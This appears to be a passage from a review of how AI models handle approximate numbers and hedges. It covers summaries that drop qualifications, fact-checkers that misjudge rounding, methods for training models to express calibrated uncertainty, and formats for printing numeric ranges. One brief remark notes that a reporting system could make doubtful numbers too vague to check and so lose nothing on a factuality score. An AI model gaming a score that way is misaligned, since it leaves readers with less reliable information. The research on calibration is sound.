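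The final figure should have included the original range, for example "$1.3 million to $13 million, based on a rough estimate of the number of cases". Someone who budgeted $2.68 million could fall short by as much as $10.7 million. If the cost per case were also uncertain, say between $1,000 and $1,700, the range would widen to between $1 million (1,000 cases at $1,000) and $17 million (10,000 cases at $1,700).

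How much harm the summary did depends on what the agency meant by "on the order of 2,000". If it used the phrase loosely to mean 1,900 to 2,100, the total should have been $2.55 million to $2.81 million, and the summary did little harm. A model that summarises the report usually can't tell which meaning the agency intended, so it should keep the original phrase. The table should have separate columns for the lowest and highest values, because a spreadsheet can't calculate with a phrase.

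### Summaries that claim more than the paper

There is good evidence that models drop other kinds of qualification when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models were versions of GPT, Claude and LLaMA, plus DeepSeek, and the newest date from early 2025. They summarised 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full articles about clinical studies.

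The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the summaries. The first was a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was a result stated in the present tense, when the past tense would have limited it to the people studied. The third was a recommendation to act, such as to use a treatment, when the paper only described results.

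The odds that a text contained a broad conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries as for the original abstracts. The odds were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary. Setting the models to give their most predictable output reduced the odds by 76%.

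For the clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The difference in frequency was smaller. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for instance, 83% of the models' would have. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

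The study measures overbroad claims, not lost approximators. If "about 2,000 patients recovered" in a paper became "2,000 patients recovered" in a summary, the researchers would have recorded no change, because both statements are in the past tense and give a quantity. The most frequent change they found was from a quantity to a general statement, which loses the number as well as any hedge. Measuring lost approximators would require matching each hedged number in a source with the same number in the summary, then recording whether the hedge was kept and, if it was replaced, whether the replacement implied a narrower range.

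### Hedges that disappear between checks

A check can also miss a lost hedge because it runs before the hedge is dropped. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a collection of documents for interesting findings and writes reports about them. One model proposes a finding, and a separate model checks it against the sources before the system writes the report. Later, the system scores the report for reliability and combines several reports into broader ones. A figure could therefore pass the first check as "on the order of 2,000", then become "about 2,000" in the report and "2,000" in the combined version. The later scoring would catch this only if it compared the hedges as well as the numbers.

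An automated check of a finished report has to keep the hedges when it splits the text into claims. In *DailyReport*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash extract factual claims from reports by 17 AI systems and check them against the web. They instructed the model to keep all the information in the original sentence, so "about 2,000" should keep its "about". Each table cell becomes a separate claim, with its row and column headings added. If a fact appears in both the text and a table, the model has to keep both versions. So if a report has "about 2,000" in a paragraph and "2,000" in a table, the model may well check one claim with the hedge and one without it.

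Han and colleagues also have the model leave out vague statements that nobody could verify objectively, such as "100 times quieter than daytime". The model would decide whether "on the order of 2,000 cases" is too vague. A report's factuality score depends on the share of extracted claims that are correct, so a system would lose nothing on this score by making a doubtful number too vague to check.

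### Whether 104 supports "about 100"

Suppose a report has "about 100" where its source has 104. Ferson and colleagues' formula gives "about 100" a typical width of 19, or a range from 91 to 109, so a typical reader would accept 104. A range centred on 100 must be at least 8 wide to include 104, and if readers vary as much as the people in that study did, roughly three quarters of them would have a range that wide. A checker that answers only yes or no will therefore disagree with some readers whichever answer it gives.

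*TABVER* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) uses natural logic, which compares a claim with its evidence phrase by phrase and works out how the sets the phrases describe are related. "About a hundred goals" describes a set of numbers that includes 99 and 101, so evidence of 99 goals supports the claim. Evidence of 104 goals also supports it if the set extends that far. But "2 goals" and "5 goals" normally exclude each other, so evidence of 5 goals refutes a claim of 2.

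Aly and Vlachos let a number without a hedge match either its exact value or any value in its pragmatic halo, so evidence of 101 goals supports "a hundred goals" if 101 is in the halo of 100. The halo might include 101 in a social media post but would be empty in a scientific article.

This leaves open how wide the set for "about 100" is. TabVer learns which numbers to accept from 64 training claims for which the researchers wrote out the reasoning by hand. To see what it had learned, they altered a number in each of 91 claims supported by Wikipedia tables. They compared TabVer with a fine-tuned language model and with Binder, which turns claims into database queries. The table shows how often each system's correct verdict of "supported" stayed the same after the change.

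| Change to the number | Language model | Binder | TabVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 63.4% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Add or subtract 10% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 26.3% |
| Round it | 33.3% | 47.4% | 30.3% |
| Round it and add "about", "around" or "approximately" | 40.6% | 56.4% | 57.0% |

Adding a hedge made TabVer accept rounded numbers nearly twice as often, a far larger effect than on the other two systems. TabVer's strictness about unhedged numbers fits its training data, because the people who labelled the claims had instructions to mark such numbers as wrong unless they matched exactly. With looser instructions, the same system might have learned to accept rounding. The ideal score in the last row is below 100% because one rounding rule was so coarse that it would turn 149 into "about 100".

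In principle, natural logic can also detect a lost hedge. If the claim is "2,000 cases" and the evidence is "on the order of 2,000 cases", the evidence covers a larger set of values than the claim. It is compatible with the claim but doesn't establish it, so the right verdict is "not enough information". But TabVer takes its evidence from tables, where the hedge is often already missing.

### Declared rules for rounding and tolerance

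Another option is to state the permitted difference in advance. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that a model tag each number it takes from a database with the record it came from. An ordinary program then compares the displayed number with the recorded one and visibly marks it as verified if the two match under a declared rule. Numbers that fail the comparison get a warning, and numbers without a tag get no mark.

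There are four kinds of rule. The numbers may have to match exactly, match after rounding, or match after a change of scale, as with 2K and 2,000. The remaining rule allows a tolerance, but only if the displayed number comes with a hedge such as "about". If *s* is the displayed number and *r* the recorded one, the condition is

|*s* − *r*| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |*r*|)

δ is a fixed amount and ρ is a share of the recorded number, and the program uses whichever allows the larger difference. If δ is zero and ρ is 5%, a recorded value of 104 allows a difference of 5.2, so "about 100" passes. If ρ is 3%, the allowed difference is only 3.12, so "about 100" fails. The table shows the verdicts for a recorded value of 104. Solatorio writes the rounding rule for decimal places, but it works the same way for tens.

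| Rule | "100" | "about 100" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fails | fails |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | passes | passes |
| 5% tolerance with a hedge | fails | passes |
| 3% tolerance with a hedge | fails | fails |

This approach lets everyone see the rule and argue about it. Solatorio suggests that data providers choose rules to suit the subject, such as exact matches for drug doses, one decimal place for economic growth and a limited tolerance for journalism. However, a rule that is too strict or too loose can do harm. With a tolerance of 50%, for example, "about 100" would count as verified even if the recorded value were 149.

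The rounding rule is also flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, a displayed growth rate of 6.4% would pass when the recorded rate was 5.6%, because both become 6. The program should round only the recorded number and require the displayed number to equal the result.

In the sample program, Solatorio uses only the exact rule. The database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, the model writes 5.69%, and the program adds a warning. Hardly any reader would want the other twelve decimal places, and a reader who sees many such warnings may start to ignore them.

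A more basic limitation is that the program compares the displayed number with a single recorded value. If someone has entered the agency's "on the order of 2,000 cases" in the database as 2,000, then "2,000 cases" matches exactly and gets the mark. The check would make readers more confident in a number that has lost its hedge. The total cost of $2,680,000 would get no mark, because the method doesn't yet cover calculated figures.

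### A judge that rejected any rounding

Language models that check claims can make the same mistake as the sample program. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen3 model write claims from statistics published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They let the model round numbers so that the claims would sound natural. The same model and Llama 3.3 70B then each judged whether the claims were true to the data.

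Llama often marked a claim as false if it contained any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow "minor rounding differences". In the final results, Llama marked 1% of about 104,000 claims as false and Qwen3 marked 5%. Most of the Qwen3 rejections that the researchers checked were still due to minor rounding. Because the dataset kept only claims that both judges accepted, it probably contains fewer rounded numbers than the researchers intended.

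"Minor" leaves the judge to decide how much rounding is acceptable. A clearer prompt would state the condition, for example that a bare number passes only if it equals the source value rounded to the last digit shown. If the source value is 5.692%, then 5.69% and 5.7% would pass and 5.8% would fail. Round numbers need an extra condition, because 100 could be a value rounded to the nearest one, ten or hundred. The prompt could allow rounding to the nearest ten for a number of that size, so 100 would pass for a source value of 104 but not for 149.

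The false claims in this dataset are a poor test of such rules. To make a number false, Devasier and colleagues multiplied it by a factor such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2. A judge that allowed errors of up to 20% would catch them all, though many readers would consider that margin too lenient.

### "About 50 years" and "about 5 years"

One way to test whether a hedge makes a wrong number acceptable is to add the same hedge to a right number and a wrong one. Aarnes and Setty (2026) did this in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, using real claims from a fact-checking dataset, each paired with the correct evidence. They inserted "about" into 139 true claims in two ways. In one version, they kept the value, so "50 years" became "about 50 years" and the claim stayed true. In the other, they changed the value, for example to "about 5 years", and labelled the claim false. They give this example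 but no minimum distance for what counts as a changed value.

The models included GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of the small open model Qwen3-8B. Some versions of Qwen3-8B had extra training on claims with altered numbers. The alterations included adding "about", writing digits as words, replacing a number with a range, and hiding the number. The last column of the table is the average of the other two. A model that either accepted every claim or rejected every claim would score 50% there.

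| Model | Caught the false version | Accepted the harmless "about" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 92.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 85.1% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained only on unaltered claims | 8.6% | 96.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on every alteration except "about" | 97.8% | 54.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on every alteration | 95.7% | 89.2% | 92.4% |

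Two versions of Qwen3-8B made opposite errors. The version trained only on unaltered claims accepted more than 90% of the false versions. Aarnes and Setty explain that it had learned to confirm a claim's wording instead of comparing the number with the evidence. The version trained on every alteration except "about" caught nearly all the false claims but rejected almost half of the true ones. Its training data included many altered claims that were false, but no true claims with "about" added. Someone who compared the models only by how many false claims they caught would choose this version.

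GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of unaltered true claims and 23% of true claims with a harmless "about" added, so the hedge raised its rejection rate by only 1 percentage point. The increase was 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 points for Qwen3-8B without extra training.

If most of the changed values are as far off as "about 5 years", catching them reveals little about how large an error a model will accept. A change from 50 to "about 45 years" would reveal more, but people would disagree about whether the claim was still true. In a fair test, researchers would first ask people which values they accept for "about 45", then check whether the model becomes less likely to accept a value as fewer people do.

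### When close enough is still wrong

The version of Qwen3-8B that did best on "about" did badly on one-sided phrases such as "more than". Aarnes and Setty tested it on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit. In the cases they used, the two versions often differed only in a number, so that one supported the claim and the other refuted it. The model accepted $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million", an answer that would have been right for "about $25 million".

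The model wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5% of these pairs, compared with 8.4% for the original Qwen3-8B. Training on altered claims had led it to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, regardless of what the claim said about them. Describing the problem in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

Aly and Vlachos found a similar problem when they replaced numbers with phrases such as "at most 10" and "at most 15". If the true number is 12, only "at most 15" is correct. The fine-tuned language model kept its verdict of "supported" for 37.8% of the correct phrases and 32.9% of the incorrect ones, so it barely distinguished between them. TabVer kept that verdict for 49.1% of the correct phrases and 31.8% of the incorrect ones.

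Aarnes and Setty largely solved the problem for Qwen3-8B by training it on both datasets together. The model was then right about 98% of the time on each, slightly better than a version trained on that dataset alone, so learning to apply "more than" strictly did not make it worse at judging the other altered claims.

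## Training models to hedge in step with their confidence

Researchers have developed several ways to bring a model's hedges closer to its internal confidence, or to how often its answers are true. Some retrain the model, and others correct its wording afterwards. To compare them, suppose a user asks who directed a little-known film, and seven of ten sampled answers name the same person. The right hedge depends on whether it should express how confident the model is in that answer or how likely the answer is to be true.

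### Fine-tuning a model on its own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning aims only at the model's internal confidence, so it needs no correct answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, start with a model and a list of questions, and create training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims. (They skipped this step in practice, because at least 98% of the short answers made only one claim.)
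3. For each claim, calculate the share of the other sampled answers that do not contradict it.
4. Look up the hedge for that share in a table.
5. Add the hedge to the claim, and join the claims into a new answer.

The table draws on the averages that Vogel and colleagues calculated from 21 studies of how people read probability words.

| Share of other answers that agree | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible |
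| 10–20% | almost impossible |
| 20–30% | unlikely |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

In the film example, each of the seven matching answers agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so its hedge is "likely". If the other three answers name three different people, each agrees with none of the others, so its hedge is "impossible".

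The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set about people such as directors and authors. They then fine-tuned three small open models on hedged answers. The fine-tuned models can hedge as they write, without repeated sampling.

The researchers scored each model by sorting its answers into ten bands by internal confidence, averaging the faithfulness scores within each band, and then averaging the bands. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because it is faithful only in the highest bands. Before tuning, the largest model, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.52, or 0.58 when told to hedge. Tuning raised its score to 0.78 when a second model had worked the hedges into the training answers, and to 0.73 when the researchers had just added a sentence such as "It is likely." Scores were similar on two other sets of questions.

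Tuning lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The gap was larger, up to 6.9 points, when the untuned model was told to hedge. That comparison may be unfair, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, and an untuned model that hedges at length may mention several names.

A more serious weakness is how the tuned model words its guesses. In the version with woven-in hedges, 34% of the PopQA answers sounded "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model said in one sampled answer that it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. Most readers would take this as a denial, but it is the model's guess. "I don't know, but my guess is Roger Michell" would be much clearer.

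Ten samples are also too few to justify "impossible". If the model gives an answer 28% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that none of the other nine samples will match it. Likewise, seven matching answers out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 93%, a range that runs from "somewhat doubtful" to "certain" in the table. Training on thousands of questions should average out some of this noise.

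Eikema and colleagues also replaced all nine phrases with others, such as "reasonably possible" for "likely", and the score rose slightly to 0.80. They conclude the method is robust to the choice of phrases. But they gave GPT-5, the model that rated the answers, the new phrases and their intended values, so the test shows that a model can learn either list, but not that people would understand both equally well.

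### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, while reinforcement learning lets it try many answers and makes the ones that earn the highest reward more likely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* to train models to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. "Metacognitive" in the title refers to a model's judgement of its own performance.

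For each question, the model writes 32 answers. Each answer's reward is a weighted sum, with the most weight on how closely the scores match the model's internal confidence. The researchers again estimate that confidence from agreement between samples. The rest of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the scores match actual accuracy, and whether the format is right. Training then favours answers whose reward is above the average for that question.

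The new element is a bonus for self-knowledge. After each answer, the researchers ask the model how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. They compare its reply, *P*, with the true figure, *G*, which is the share of sentences whose score was within 0.10 of the internal confidence:

*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *G*)²

If an answer is more faithful than the group average, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two answers are both 0.2 above average and *G* is 0.8 for each. If the model predicts 0.9 for the first, *Z* is 0.99 and the advantage grows to 0.398. If it predicts 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.64 and the advantage grows to 0.328. The first answer gains more because the model's prediction was closer to *G*.

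In a second stage, another model turns the scores into hedges. It receives the answer, several suitable hedges for each sentence and a description of the intended audience, and rewrites the text. A company could therefore change the style or the list of hedges without repeating the expensive training.

The table gives average faithfulness on ten datasets. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Liu and colleagues revised the scoring to stop penalizing models whose internal confidence covers only part of the scale.

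| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, told to hedge | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the bonus for self-knowledge | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the bonus, scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With careful prompting but no extra training, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so the small trained models were more faithful than much more capable ones. The small models' accuracy also rose, from 31 to 41% for Llama and from 55 to 57% for Qwen. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, by contrast, had cut Qwen's accuracy to 38%.

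The researchers report that the bonus improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The 63% is for Qwen, which did worse after ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training. The improvement for Llama was 9%. Some of the improvement may not come from self-knowledge, because the multiplier is large even when the model misjudges itself. A prediction that is off by 0.5 still gives a *Z* of 0.75. The bonus therefore also puts more weight on faithful answers in general, and a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning can't show how much of the improvement comes from that and how much from self-knowledge.

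The claim that the skill carries over from a single dataset also needs qualifying. The reinforcement learning used only 2,000 PopQA questions, but the models had already been fine-tuned to learn the format on about 1,800 examples from all ten test datasets, with the measured confidence filled in. This earlier fine-tuning can't explain the whole result, since Qwen had it too when it scored 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

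Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and variety. These judgements were about style and helpfulness, so they don't show whether readers inferred the right probability.

### A phrase as a spread of readings

The methods so far give each phrase one value or one band. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead treat each phrase as a distribution, because people disagree about what it means. In a survey of 142 radiologists, 18% put "possibly" at 10 to 25%, while 17% put it at 25 to 75%.

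The researchers describe each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" might be Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 50% but wide. "Exactly even odds" would have the same centre and much larger parameters. When they calculate calibration error, a statement marked "likely" counts partly towards the 60% group, partly towards the 80% group and so on, in proportions set by the curve.

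Their method then learns which phrases a writer should replace. It needs a set of past statements, the phrase used in each, and whether each statement was true. For every pair of phrases, it calculates how much replacing the first with the second would change the calibration error. It then finds the replacements that most reduce the error, while penalizing large changes in how often the writer uses each phrase. The advice can be partial, such as replacing "likely" with "maybe" 30% of the time.

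The researchers tried this on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, with each patient's two scans taken at most 12 hours apart. Because CT scans are more detailed, they treated the CT report as the truth and the X-ray report as the prediction. The radiologists tended to be overconfident with phrases such as "likely" and underconfident with phrases such as "possibly". For edema, a build-up of fluid, the program recommended writing "may" instead of "present" or "likely". This change in wording lowered the calibration error on held-out reports.

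A rule that turns "present" into "may" loses information, because it also weakens the statements of a radiologist who had clear evidence. Wang and colleagues warn against applying such a rule to every "present", and leave open whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it. The ground truth was also imperfect, because CT reports contain hedges too and the small language model that extracted the findings made errors in about 9% of cases.

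For language models, the method worked best where calibration was poor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On easier science questions, both models started with an error of 0.07 or below, and the method increased it slightly. Converting the phrases to numbers and correcting the numbers worked about as well, but someone would then have to turn the results back into words.

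### Correcting an answer after the model writes it

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* keeps the Beta distributions but corrects each answer separately. Its best version samples 20 answers, groups those that mean the same thing and takes one from the largest group. α is the number of answers in that group, and β is the number outside it. If seven of ten samples were in the largest group, the film answer would start as Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 70%.

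Next, a formula corrects the mean, μ:

μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*)

Here logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns it back. The researchers fit *w* and *b* to questions with known answers from the first 30% of each dataset. If answers with 70% agreement are right only half the time, the formula should move 70% down towards 50%. The sum α + β stays the same.

A program then searches a list of hedges for the closest matches. To build the list, the researchers had a model put each hedge into 20 sentences, and three small language models rated how confident each sentence sounded. The program shortlists the 30 hedges with the nearest means, then picks the five whose whole curves are most similar. Another model rewrites the answer using these five as a guide.

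Matching whole curves is questionable because a hedge's curve is wider when readers disagree more about its meaning, while the width of an answer's curve depends on how many samples the researchers took. Fourteen matches out of 20 give Beta(14, 6), which is narrower than the Beta(7, 3) from seven out of 10. The program may therefore choose a hedge with a more widely agreed meaning only because the researchers took more samples.

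The paper also introduces a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which captures how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning the truth. It adds 1 to α if the answer is true, or to β if it is false. It then takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old curves, and multiplies it by α + β:

FD = (α + β) × KL(Beta(α + *y*, β + 1 − *y*) ‖ Beta(α, β))

where *y* is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. For Beta(7, 3), FD is 0.21 if the film answer is right and 1.08 if it is wrong. If readers agreed much less about the wording, so that the curve was Beta(0.7, 0.3), a wrong answer would score only 0.61. Misleading everyone in the same way therefore counts as worse than confusing them.

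Despite its name, this measure differs from faithfulness as defined earlier, because it compares the wording with the truth and ignores the model's internal confidence. It also rewards understatement. Suppose 70% of such answers are true. Honest wording, at Beta(7, 3), has an average FD of 0.47, while wording that suggests 60%, at Beta(6, 4), averages 0.43, and lower is better. The paper states that FD is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one where honest probabilities get the best expected score, and advises using it alongside calibration measures.

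In tests on five open models, the version based on agreement reduced FD by 66% on two datasets and by 22% on the third, and reduced calibration error by 45 to 59%. Telling the models to hedge usually changed little. Much of the improvement probably comes from making every answer sound less sure. The original wording conveyed 78 to 84% confidence on average, but only 49 to 72% of the answers were right. The chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one improved less, from 0.51 to 0.64, 0.50 to 0.59 and 0.61 to 0.66 on the three datasets.

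The correction can also make FD worse. When the program started from how confident the original wording sounded, instead of from agreement, FD for GPT-OSS-20B nearly doubled on one dataset, from 0.58 to 1.12.

### What a reader would learn about the film

The corrected figure for the film answer depends on the dataset used to fit *w* and *b*. On TruthfulQA, agreement averaged 81% and accuracy 49%. Going from 81% to 49% divides the odds by about 4.3, and dividing the film answer's odds of 7 to 3 by the same factor gives 35%. If agreement were unrelated to accuracy on that dataset, the formula would instead give every answer the average accuracy of 49%. The corrected figure for 70% agreement should therefore lie between 35% and 49%.

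| Kind of mapping | Basis | Hedge for the film answer | What a reader would take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of phrases | 67% agreement | "likely" | about 70% |
| Score, then rewriting | score near 0.70 | one of several hedges for that score | depends on the hedge chosen |
| Correction against known answers | 35 to 49% | near "somewhat doubtful" or "possible" | an even chance at best |
| Replacement of phrases | the model's own "likely" | "maybe", if too few "likely" answers were true | about an even chance |

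A user who reads "likely" might repeat the director's name in an article, while one who reads "possible" would probably look it up. "Likely" describes the model's confidence more faithfully, but the corrected hedge, "possible", is more useful for deciding whether to trust the name if the film question resembles the questions used to make the correction. Questions chosen to invite misconceptions are a poor match for film trivia, and a developer who used them would make the model sound too doubtful.

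### Whether agreement measures knowledge

Three of the four methods rely on agreement between samples, and the evidence that agreement tracks truth is modest. In the tests in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the chance that samples agreed more on a right answer than on a wrong one was about 0.65 on all three datasets, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement was still the best or joint best of the three signals on each dataset.

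The measured agreement also depends on how researchers count refusals. Suppose seven of ten answers name the same director and the other three are refusals. Eikema and colleagues' definition gives a confidence of 100%, because a refusal doesn't contradict any answer. Liu and colleagues count an unclear comparison as half a match, which would give about 85%. A user who saw all ten answers might well say 70%.

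### Whose reading of the words counts

The phrase table fits only the average participant in the studies behind it, so a radiologist and a student could infer different probabilities from the same tuned model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's calibration error on science questions was 0.20 when it chose from phrases whose meanings came from a survey of mostly undergraduates, but 0.11 when GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and their meanings. Using the model's own meanings would improve a developer's score without making the undergraduates better informed.

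Using language models as the readers doesn't remove the problem. Ratings by the three small models in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, but the models' instructions included average human ratings from the same collection, so some of the agreement came from the instructions.

A safer design would store the confidence as a number and translate it into words separately for each audience. The two-stage method already allows this. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a number, which scored 0.81, so adding the words later seems to lose little.

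### When the model is confidently wrong

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model repeats the popular legend that Paul Revere's warning on his midnight ride was "The British are coming!", and rates this answer "probably". If all ten samples gave the same answer, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would teach the model to call it "certain". That hedge would be faithful to the model's confidence, but it would mislead the reader more than "probably" does.

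Methods that use known answers can do better here, but only on average. If a developer finds that unanimous answers about famous quotations are right 60% of the time, a correction will add as much hedging to the true quotations as to the legends. The model needs new information, for instance from a search, to tell them apart. Faithful hedges are still useful when the model's answers vary, because they show the user which ones to check first. None of the four studies measured whether people who read the new hedges made better decisions.

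### Confidence in a claim and the width of a range

All four methods deal with the probability that a claim is true, not with how far off a number might be. Suppose seven of ten answers put a march at 2,300 people. In one case the other three answers are 2,250, 2,350 and 2,400, and in another they are 900, 5,000 and 12,000. If every different number counts as a contradiction, both cases lead to "likely 2,300", although only the first justifies "about 2,300".

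If the ten answers all differ but lie between 2,250 and 2,350, the phrase table would make the model call its own estimate "impossible" because no other answer matches it, even though the model has narrowed the crowd size to within a few percent. Conformal correction, which widens ranges to fit past errors, addresses width but produces a range rather than a phrase. The hedging methods could handle the claim that "between 2,250 and 2,350 people marched", since all ten answers agree with it, but someone would first have to choose that range.

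## Choosing a phrase for a numeric range and testing whether it works

Ferson and colleagues describe a procedure that finds a phrase for a numeric range by running their width formulas in reverse. It works for narrow ranges, but if a reporter thinks that between 1,900 and 2,700 people marched, no common approximator comes close to conveying that range, so the reporter should print the range itself.

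### Running the formulas in reverse

The writer starts with the range and the kind of unit (a length of time could be in hours or days), and decides whether to describe the range from its middle or from one end. The writer then tries different combinations of approximator, unit, number and roundness. The formula for each approximator predicts how wide a range a typical reader will infer, and the writer keeps the phrase whose predicted width is closest to the real one on a logarithmic scale, where conveying half the real width is as bad as conveying double the real width. A stricter version allows only phrases whose predicted range contains the writer's whole range, so that the phrase never understates the uncertainty.

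Suppose the reporter had a good count and was sure the number was between 2,260 and 2,340, a range 80 wide. The best fit is "about 2,300", with a predicted width of 78. But that range runs from 2,261 to 2,339, so it leaves out the two end values. The stricter version would give "around 2,300", which runs from 2,256 to 2,344.

The range from 1,900 to 2,700 is 800 wide, and the same search gives much worse results.

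| Phrase | Predicted width | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| about 2,300 | 78 | 10% |
| about 2,000 | 156 | 20% |
| roughly 2,000 | 170 | 21% |
| approximately 2,000 | 185 | 23% |
| at least 2,000 | 208 | 26% |
| around 2,000 | 228 | 29% |

"Around 2,000" comes closest, but its predicted range ends at 2,114, and the reporter has to lower the estimate by 300 to get a rounder number. A typical reader takes even "at least 2,000" to mean a range only about 208 wide, although it literally allows any higher figure. "About" would convey a width near 800 only with a number like 10,000, for which the formula predicts 730.

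Some readers will allow a wider range than is typical. If readers' answers follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about 4% would give "about 2,300" a range at least 800 wide, and about 15% would do so for "around 2,000".

The procedure also has a loophole. If the writer treats "thousand" as the unit and enters the number as 2, the formula predicts a width of 0.833 thousand, or 833 people, for "about 2 thousand", which looks like an almost perfect fit. It's hard to believe that readers would give "about 2 thousand people" a range five times as wide as "about 2,000 people", although units may well affect how people read a number, since "about 2 hours" sounds looser than "about 120 minutes". The stricter version would reject the phrase anyway, because a range of that width centred on 2,000 ends at 2,416.

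Ferson and colleagues accept that their findings help writers only when the uncertainty "is not very wide". They give the example of the 1997 Red River flood. Forecasters predicted a crest of 49 feet, and residents of North Dakota and Minnesota trusted their 52-foot dikes, but the river rose above 54 feet. The researchers doubt that adding "about" would have changed the outcome. Their formula gives "about 49 feet" a width of 3.3 feet, so a typical reader would have expected at most 50.6 feet and still felt safe. A printed range with an upper end above 52 feet would have shown residents that the dikes might not hold.

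### Four ways to write a range

The reporter could write "about 2,300", "between 1,900 and 2,700", "2,300 ± 400", or "about 2,300 (between 1,900 and 2,700)". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared formats like these. In one experiment, 1,200 people read a news story about a fall in UK unemployment. The table compares each wording with a plain "116,000".

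| Wording | Made the number seem more uncertain | Lowered trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| an estimated 116,000 | no | no |
| 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000) | yes | no |
| between 17,000 and 215,000 | yes | yes |
| 116,000 (±99,000) | yes | yes |
| an estimated 116,000 (±99,000) | yes | yes |
| 116,000, plus "there is some uncertainty around this figure" | yes | yes |
| 116,000, plus "there is a range around this figure" | yes | no |

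The central figure with a range in brackets did best, since it showed readers that the figure was uncertain, and by how much, without clearly reducing trust. The evidence against "±" is weaker than the table suggests, because "101,000 (±33,000)" didn't significantly lower trust in a later experiment on migration figures. A more practical objection to "±" is that it can't describe a lopsided range, such as an estimate of 17% that could be anything from 10% to 34%.

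Van der Bles and colleagues found that "around 101,000" did no better than "estimated" at making the number seem uncertain. In Katzir and Ariel's study, acceptance of a range rose from 10% to 86% when "about" was added. These findings are compatible because Katzir and Ariel asked what the speaker had conveyed, while van der Bles and colleagues asked how certain or uncertain the number seemed. A reader can know that "around 101,000" allows 102,000 and still regard it as a solid official figure.

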